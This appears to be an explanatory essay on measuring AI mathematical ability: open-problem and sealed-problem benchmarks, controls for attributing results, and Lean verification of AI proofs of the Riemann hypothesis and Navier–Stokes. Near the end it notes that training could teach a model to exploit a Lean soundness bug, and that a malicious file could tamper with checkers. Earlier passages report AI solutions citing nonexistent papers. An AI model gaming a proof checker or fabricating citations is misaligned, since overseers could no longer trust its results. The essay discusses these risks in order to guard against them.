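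METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is a substantial example of outside access. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw internal benchmark scores and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, and it needs their cooperation to continue.

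Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and a second group of auditors with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the details. McCandlish also said METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators. KSL describes the company as "welcoming" those evaluators, but this does not show that any had started work.

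OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish a measurement from inside their training runs. In November Pachocki released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic released its own on 4 December. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, given everything before it, then:

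loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Researchers often express a model's loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models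 with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. Loss is attractive for early detection because a laboratory can measure it while a model is still in pretraining, before anyone has devised a test for the model.

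## Open problems, sealed solutions and problems built backwards

An ordinary answer key has to come from people who can solve the questions, and once it is public, later models may learn it in training. Testers can avoid this by using open problems, which nobody has solved. They can also use problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, and keep those solutions sealed until the test is over. Or they can choose an answer first and build a problem around it.

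### Open problems

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. From about three million questions, automatic rules kept only those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers. Language models then tried to answer the remaining questions and judged whether each was clear, objective and hard, and people picked the final 500. Most are about science and mathematics, but a few ask for something else, such as the title of a novel from part of its plot.

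The questions had no answer key, so the researchers had models screen the answers. One check has a model guess the question from the answer, then compares the guess with the real question. Another tests for errors of fact and logic, and the last assesses whether the answer is correct and complete. Human experts then review the answers that pass every check.

The researchers tested the reliability of such screening on 500 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had the answer key. About 13% of the answers were right. The most precise version of the screening passed a quarter of the right answers and only 5.5% of the wrong ones, but 60% of the answers it passed were still wrong because wrong answers were so much more common.

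This problem gets worse as the questions get harder. If only 2.5% of the answers had been right, about nine in ten of those that passed would have been wrong. The best model passed the screening on 15% of the unsolved questions, but when people checked passing answers to 91 questions, they accepted answers to only 10. The rejected answers often cited references that do not exist. Even a correct answer may be less impressive than it looks, because "unsolved" here means only that nobody had answered the question on that website.

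The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark avoids the screening problem by having a computer check proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Many that AI had already solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, which is partly why Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark. He chose 68 conjectures for the new test, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

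*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had no internet access, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and the other four models solved nothing. In further attempts, some with larger budgets and different harnesses, Astra solved three more problems.

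| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, since its 16 selections give 16 different sums. Doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2^(n−1), which is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no such fraction exists, so the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n when n is large enough.

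A verified solution proves that the model, with that harness and budget, could do something nobody is known to have done before. It is weaker evidence that the model is better than mathematicians in general. People have already solved the problems they could, so the human score on any set of open problems starts at zero. A model whose strengths merely differ from people's would solve a few, even if it were worse at research overall. Many mathematicians had worked on most of the problems Bloom selected, which reduces this concern but cannot remove it.

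Failures are harder to interpret. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's example is Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the disproof relied on. A conjecture might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Or the model might have been unlucky. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed.

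A set of open problems also shrinks as people and models solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions from any source by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Models that finish training after a solution appears may have learned it, so Epoch AI plans to compare them only on the problems that were still open at the time. The jump from 2 solutions to 17 within two months shows that a fixed-budget score can reveal little about what a company can do with its own models and money.

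Some benchmarks use open problems whose answers are objects that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. This avoids having to write proofs in Lean but excludes most of mathematics, where the goal is a general proof. It can also leave a model looking for something that does not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of 50 such problems, estimates that 10–40% of them have no solution of the required kind.

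### Sealed solutions

With a sealed problem, the testers know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it was to find. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had solved all ten, with proofs of no more than about five pages each, but had not published the solutions. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and revealed them eight days after the questions. The encryption kept the answers from the models, and posting them in advance showed that the mathematicians had not changed them after seeing the entries.

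The February round was open to anyone and had no formal grading. Mathematicians discussed the entries on a message board. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think had solved two of the ten problems in the setters' preliminary tests. Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the entries together solved at least six, although some entries were nearly impossible to check.

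The difference between two and six is hard to attribute to the models' ability. Scientific American reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, but that people had helped with some entries to an unknown extent. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Recognising the best attempt is part of the work of solving a problem, so people contributed to those results too.

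For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four systems, all built on public models, had 24 hours for ten new problems and no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them, with two or three referees for each solution. The grades were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. Referees treated an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without having the correction checked.

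Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two grades. The problem-setters had recorded in advance how long their own proofs took, which gives a rough human reference, but the time a person needs is evidently a poor guide to what a model will find hard. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken one mathematician about two weeks of part-time work.

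The referees also noticed that solutions were often detailed on routine steps and vague on the hardest ones. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to another problem borrowed phrasing, sometimes line by line, from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. These flaws make proofs slow to check, because the steps that need the most checking are explained the least.

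In October the third round therefore introduced negative scores for wrong proofs. If a right proof gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and a blank scores zero, a system with probability p of being right can expect 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic based on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. A mathematician who has to read the output might prefer this to a system that solves slightly more problems but never leaves one blank.

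In October, the best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. First Proof (2026) reports that each had solved two fewer in June, and that every October problem was solved by at least one system. The page limit for the human proofs also rose from 8 to 12. This looks like real progress, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

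Sealed problems can show that a system is faster or broader than the people who set them, but not that it can solve something no person can, because someone has already solved each one. They also take a lot of work. Each problem can be used only once, and every round has needed new research and, since June, about 30 expert referees. First Proof plans its next round for January 2027. The best system has scored nine out of ten, so First Proof will probably need harder problems to separate the leading systems.

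### Problems built backwards

A setter who starts from the answer does not need to be able to solve the problem. For example, multiplying the primes 7,919 and 8,191 by hand takes a minute or two and gives 64,864,529. Someone who sees only the product has to find a number that divides it. If they try the primes in order, they will reach 7,919 on the thousandth attempt. The setter can check their answer with one multiplication.

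If each prime has one more digit, the multiplication takes only slightly longer, but the number of primes to try grows about eightfold. Much better methods exist than trying primes in order, but even the best public ones slow down sharply as the numbers grow. The setter can therefore make the problem as hard as they like, so the test never saturates.

Such a test could detect an ability well beyond any human method. Suppose a tester chooses a number that the best public program could factor only with 1,000 times the computing power available to the model. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had found a better method, unless the primes had leaked or the tester had chosen them carelessly. The tester would not have to understand the method to know that it worked. But the test covers only factoring, so a model could fail it despite being superhuman at most of mathematics.

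Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to test something more general. In their test, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, models must find the pattern behind data, infer causes from results, and predict and generate short sequences. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes science as a form of compression, in which a good theory is a short set of rules that accounts for many observations. For example, the digits 14159265 look random, but a short program that calculates pi can produce them and any number of further digits.

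Tasks that ask for a short program producing a given output are easy to build backwards. The setter writes a short program, runs it and shows only the output. Anyone can then check a proposed program by running it and comparing its output with the one shown. The model can also beat the answer key by finding a shorter program than the setter's, which an ordinary benchmark question doesn't allow.

Zenil's standard for superintelligence is much stricter than the usual meaning of superhuman. He requires a system to be flawless, so a model that outperformed every person but made occasional mistakes would not qualify. He also found that newer versions of models did worse than older ones, and took this as evidence that developers optimise them for tests designed around human intelligence. That may be right, but his test could also be missing what has improved, since models were solving open mathematical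 problems in the same period. Zenil attributes those successes to systems that combine a language model with separate tools for logic. If so, testing the language model alone would underestimate what people can do with the whole system.

Another proposal is to let the AI system write the test. The system would seem to show superhuman ability if it posed questions that experts could not answer with all their usual tools, then revealed answers they could easily verify. However, it could create such questions without special ability by working backwards from the answers. For example, any computer can multiply two large primes to produce a number that is hard to factor. One version of the proposal therefore requires the system to solve its own test without the answers. A tester could enforce this by giving only the questions to a fresh copy of the model.

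Something close to this has already happened by accident. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that certain polynomial formulas can always be reversed, and people can check an explicit counterexample with routine algebra. Mathematicians had already tried to settle this famous question. If a model invents its own questions, however, somebody has to pay experts to attempt them, since a question may be unanswered only because nobody has spent a week on it.

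### Where a result came from

A model can answer a hard problem correctly without having a new ability. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Weil deleted his post. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. Finding ten overlooked solutions is useful, and possibly more than most mathematicians could do in the same time, but it shows an ability to search the literature rather than to prove new theorems.

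Many cases are less clear, because a proof may combine known results in a new way. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", and the magazine notes that judging originality is even harder than judging correctness. Requiring the problem to be open helps only if someone has searched the literature thoroughly.

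The unit-distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a particular construction was essentially the best possible, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a better one. Litt, whom OpenAI had consulted to verify the proof, considered it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously up to then.

The writer Erik Hoel accepts the result but argues in *But Dumbo could already fly?* that it does not show the new model to be more capable than earlier ones, because showing that would require controls. The mathematician Xiao Ma had reportedly got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to produce the same disproof. Hoel read the transcript and thought Ma's hints were slight. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, then asked it to develop one of them. Noam Brown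 of OpenAI replied that the new model is important because it makes such discoveries easier.

The hint may have helped more than Hoel allows. If a model would normally spend 95% of its effort trying to prove the conjecture, telling it that the conjecture is false lets it put up to 20 times as much effort into a disproof. But a tester could give such a hint without knowing the truth, by running every open problem twice and telling the model once that the statement is true and once that it is false.

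The number of problems OpenAI tried before this one also matters. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving any given open Erdős problem. If its developer runs it once on all 652, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998^652, or about 73%. A single announced solution therefore barely distinguishes this model from one that is five times better. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". The same information is missing for OpenAI's next batch of results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that the company announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems, with tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. That figure covers only the solutions OpenAI announced, not the problems on which Astra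 failed.

Each alternative explanation calls for its own control.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The solution was already in the literature | Experts search for earlier work, and the model has no internet access |
| Older models could have done it too | Older models get the same prompt and tools |
| The new model had more computing power | Every model gets the same budget |
| The developer tried many problems and one worked | The developer fixes the list of problems in advance and reports every failure |
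| People supplied the key idea | The developer publishes the prompts and full transcripts |

FrontierMath Erdős applies most of these controls. It even excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405, because Astra had been metered at another model's prices and had gone over budget. But two solutions against none is weak evidence of a difference between Astra and any one of the older models. If the two models were equally able, both solutions would come from Astra a quarter of the time by luck.

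The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. After solving problem 74 in the benchmark run, Astra solved it in all five further attempts, while each of the four older models had failed its only attempt. If all five models were equally good at this problem, four failures in ten attempts would all fall on the older models less than 1% of the time. Higher spending does not explain the difference, since each of Astra's solutions cost less than $300. The varied harnesses in the later attempts might explain some of it.

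A similar experiment could settle the unit-distance case. OpenAI would give its internal model and several older ones the same neutral request to prove or disprove the conjecture, with the same budget and perhaps 20 attempts each, and publish every result. The older models would need to have finished training before May 2026 and have no internet access. If the new model succeeded 8 times and an older one once, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally able. If both succeeded equally often, the discovery would be due more to OpenAI's decision to try the problem than to its new model. It would also mean that ChatGPT's paying customers had access to a model that could refute a famous conjecture before anyone noticed.

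## Machine-checked proofs

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even when nobody understands it, if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. In autumn 2026, mathematicians relied on Lean to judge two very large results from AI, on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Checking proofs by machine is an older idea than language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that after four years of review, twelve referees were only 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, a project that ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

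### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. Every such object has a type, which records what it proves, and checking a proof means confirming that the types fit together. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => h₂ (h₁ p)
```

The first line is the statement that, for any claims P, Q and R, if P implies Q (h₁) and Q implies R (h₂), then P implies R. The second line is the proof object, which takes a proof p of P, applies h₁ to get a proof of Q, then applies h₂ to get a proof of R.

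Lean checks this by confirming that h₁ is given the proof of P it needs, that h₂ is given the proof of Q it needs, and that the result proves R, as the statement requires. It would reject h₁ (h₂ p), because h₂ needs a proof of Q and p only proves P. The routine doesn't depend on what P, Q and R are about, so it also works on a proof about prime numbers, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

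People rarely write out whole proof objects. They use shortcuts, which a large program called the elaborator expands into a proof object. The kernel, a much smaller program, then accepts or rejects each step. The kernel should catch any mistake by the elaborator or the author, so only the kernel has to be free of errors. Xataka compares it to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing the business. Lean checks only the statement it receives, however, so it may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

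The statement and the proof are separate. The American Institute of Mathematics has a file of unsolved problems in Lean that includes this line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, defines the Riemann hypothesis as `RiemannHypothesis`. A Lean file can state it as a theorem and put `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean compiles this with only a warning, so compiling does not show that a file proves anything. Proving the hypothesis would require replacing `sorry` with an actual proof.

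### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the zeta function to other values of s. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

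Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had presented the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he and Claude began the main work on 6 October and made the decisive advance on 15 November. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the Lean code.

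Alpöge released the result without an ordinary paper. According to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, he thought it would be out of place to publish an unreadable text written by AI, and felt guilty about not providing an explanation. He also said his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this figure was a joke, for which he later apologised. The number of lines is therefore a better guide to the proof's length.

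On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in it (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

Nine days earlier, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem. He asks whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities checked nearly the same four points.

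Compiling the code was the easiest test. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a public log from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Dozens of people also built the library independently and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched all 61.5 billion bytes. These builds make it very unlikely that one faulty or compromised computer produced the result.

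Someone who can read formal statements has to check them for unexpected details and decide whether those details are harmless. In Mathlib, for example, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is harmless, though it may look suspicious. The zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value at 1 and excludes that point from the hypothesis.

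Mathlib's definition is also trustworthy because Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, along with a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof uses closely related functions, and a badly wrong definition of them would probably have hindered it. Sutherland also examined whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, another good way to detect a faulty definition.

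Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that the installed Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of "RiemannHypothesis".

The next check was for hidden assumptions. Lean can list every axiom (a statement it accepts without proof) that a theorem depends on. If Alpöge's code had assumed the hypothesis or contained a "sorry", the list would have shown it. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms, which express ideas used in ordinary mathematics. One treats two claims as equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same.

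Finally, several programs checked the proof's individual steps.

| Checker | What it is | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official checker | Accepted every file separately; a check of the whole exported proof was still running |
| nanoda | An independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted the whole export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Another independent kernel | Accepted the whole export in about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
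| lean4lean | A further proof checker | Accepted every file, after a second run with a higher step limit for five of them |

Checking files separately is slightly weaker than checking the whole proof, because each file relies on results from earlier files and a separate check is only as good as the earlier files it loads. A user in a Lean community discussion (2025) guessed that confirming a single theorem across many files would probably require replaying them all together. nanoda and con-leche did this, so the unfinished run of Lean's own kernel matters less.

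The checkers are not fully independent, since they implement the same logic and some of them read the same exported file. The chance that all three wrongly accept this proof could therefore be higher than the one in a billion that would follow if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The joint statement partly answers this concern. Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO attributes the same guarantee to nanoda and con-leche, but Mint's version is closer to the statement's wording.

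Sutherland's log also discloses that he ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic, the company behind the proof. This would be a serious weakness if his log were the only evidence, but many others repeated parts of the work. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all the files himself and ran nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 declarations without an error. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of anything odd at "approximately zero", and the evidence supports his estimate.

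### What the certificate covers

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks cover five main theorems, including a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. *Гипотеза Римана* notes that this does not automatically extend to wider classes of functions. Alpöge expects to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis too, but nobody has certified that.

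The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has been more cautious. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. No journal had published a complete, readable account by December, so the two years had apparently not begun. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. It seems reasonable to treat whether to award the prize as a separate question from whether the theorem is true.

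A rival proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had worked on it for twelve years without AI, and Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor, posted Masullo's unfinished manuscript. It runs to more than 900 pages and has no Lean version. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through it in late November. Although Masullo's proof was written for human readers, mathematicians had more confidence in the machine-checked one, which nobody could read, and they reached that confidence in about a day.

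Daniel Litt called the certified proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it. Oxford's James Maynard welcomed the solution with delight, although getting it from AI struck him as "slightly unsatisfying". In his view, establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, which would mean finding the essential ideas in the huge formal proof. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains some of the mathematics.

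Even Alpöge does not claim to have mastered the argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes him describing how he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. One step needed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

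This is strong testimony that Claude had ideas that an expert in the field did not. But it is one person's account, and Alpöge works for the company that made Claude. The certificate confirms the theorem but cannot show how he and Claude divided the work. According to menow.fr, the published documents contain no procedure that an ordinary user could repeat.

The episode also shows how quickly a result can go from discovery to confirmation. According to thezvi, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement. Alpöge and Claude made the decisive advance on 15 November, the public heard of it on 20 November, and the certificate followed on 21 November. Checking therefore caused less delay than the decision about when to announce.

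### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Institute's other prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal model had found a flow that does not. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

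The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that helped the agents find the proof. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

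Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same rate. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

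Writing the proof in Lean probably cost much less than it would have by hand. Cook (2026) estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. Astra took 17 hours, which one of his readers estimated cost $1–2 million, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. Both estimates are rough, but 17 hours is far less than the eleven years the Kepler project took. If formal proofs keep getting cheaper, the lack of one will become a reason to doubt a new AI result in mathematics.

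The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a smooth flow can break down, and they allow a smooth external force. OpenAI proved C and D, which is enough to resolve the prize problem as written. Its example needs the force, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest if nothing pushed it. The example therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

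In September, the main evidence that the proof was correct was OpenAI's report that Lean had accepted it. Scientific American wrote that such a check "all but guarantees" correctness, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still allowed for further scrutiny. OpenAI published the Lean code, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution of their own.

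Buckmaster and OpenAI had already disagreed about credit. Scientific American reports that he and Alpöge had spent about a year developing a method from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with help from Anthropic's models. On 15 August the pair used it to prove that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning which method they were using. OpenAI denies this, saying that on 1 September it heard only that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

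OpenAI also concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. OpenAI's strongest argument is that the proofs differ considerably. The pair's result for the frictionless fluid involves an external force, unlike OpenAI's. Axios points out that the dispute matters to any researcher who uses an AI laboratory's tools on unpublished work. Lean cannot settle the dispute because a formal proof does not show where its ideas came from.

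The two sides at least agreed that formal checks are valuable. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster announced three results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

Some mathematicians object to results of this kind even when they are correct. ENTER.CO reports that the Association for Human Mathematics published a protest questioning whether such work should count as an advance for the discipline. Other researchers dismissed this as a profession protecting itself. But the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which sets out values its supporters want to preserve, gives a more general reason for the objection, saying that proofs should impart understanding as well as certainty.

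### How a checked proof can mislead

A mistranslated statement is probably the most dangerous error, because no number of kernels can detect it. Suppose someone formalises the Riemann hypothesis as "every zero of the zeta function with real part above 1 has real part 1/2", when the condition should be that the real part lies between 0 and 1. The formalised statement looks roughly right, but it is trivially true because the function has no zeros with real part above 1. Every kernel would accept a short proof of it.

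A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what has been proved, either. In 2025 a member of the Lean community posted a project that supposedly compiled with no new axioms and no gaps, and that included a theorem named RH. Lean lets people give that name to any statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the formal statement as a translation that a person has to read, and notes that "sorry" and added axioms can also mislead anyone who checks only whether the code compiles. It also warns about commands that rely on Lean's compiler for part of the checking, because people then have to trust far more code than the kernel.

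The kernel itself can have bugs. Buzzard's post mentions that Lean had a soundness bug (a fault that can let the kernel accept a false proof) and might have more. One such fault could be enough to prove anything, because if the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, the ordinary rules of logic allow a proof of every other statement in a line or two. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

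This precaution matters more with AI than with human authors. A mathematician who found a bug in the kernel would probably report it, but reinforcement learning could teach a model to exploit it if that were easier than proving the theorem. A model that makes millions of attempts is also much more likely to hit a soundness bug that might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

A malicious Lean file could also try to interfere with the tools that check it, because Lean files can run programs while they compile. Many of the shortcuts work this way. To guard against this, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the Riemann proof as plain data that cannot run anything, and gave that to the independent checkers. In some ways a proof checked like this is easier to trust than a human proof, because a kernel cannot be swayed by a confident style or a famous name, as a human reader may be.

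The last problem is that a written paper may claim more than its formal proof establishes, so what people read can be wrong even when the proof has passed every kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This was a small self-audit, so it does not show how common the problem is.

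The same audit found that two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and that some lists of axioms had changed although the theorems had not. People who want to repeat a check therefore need the versions of Lean and its libraries that the author used. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a proper Lean project records these versions so that others can compile it.

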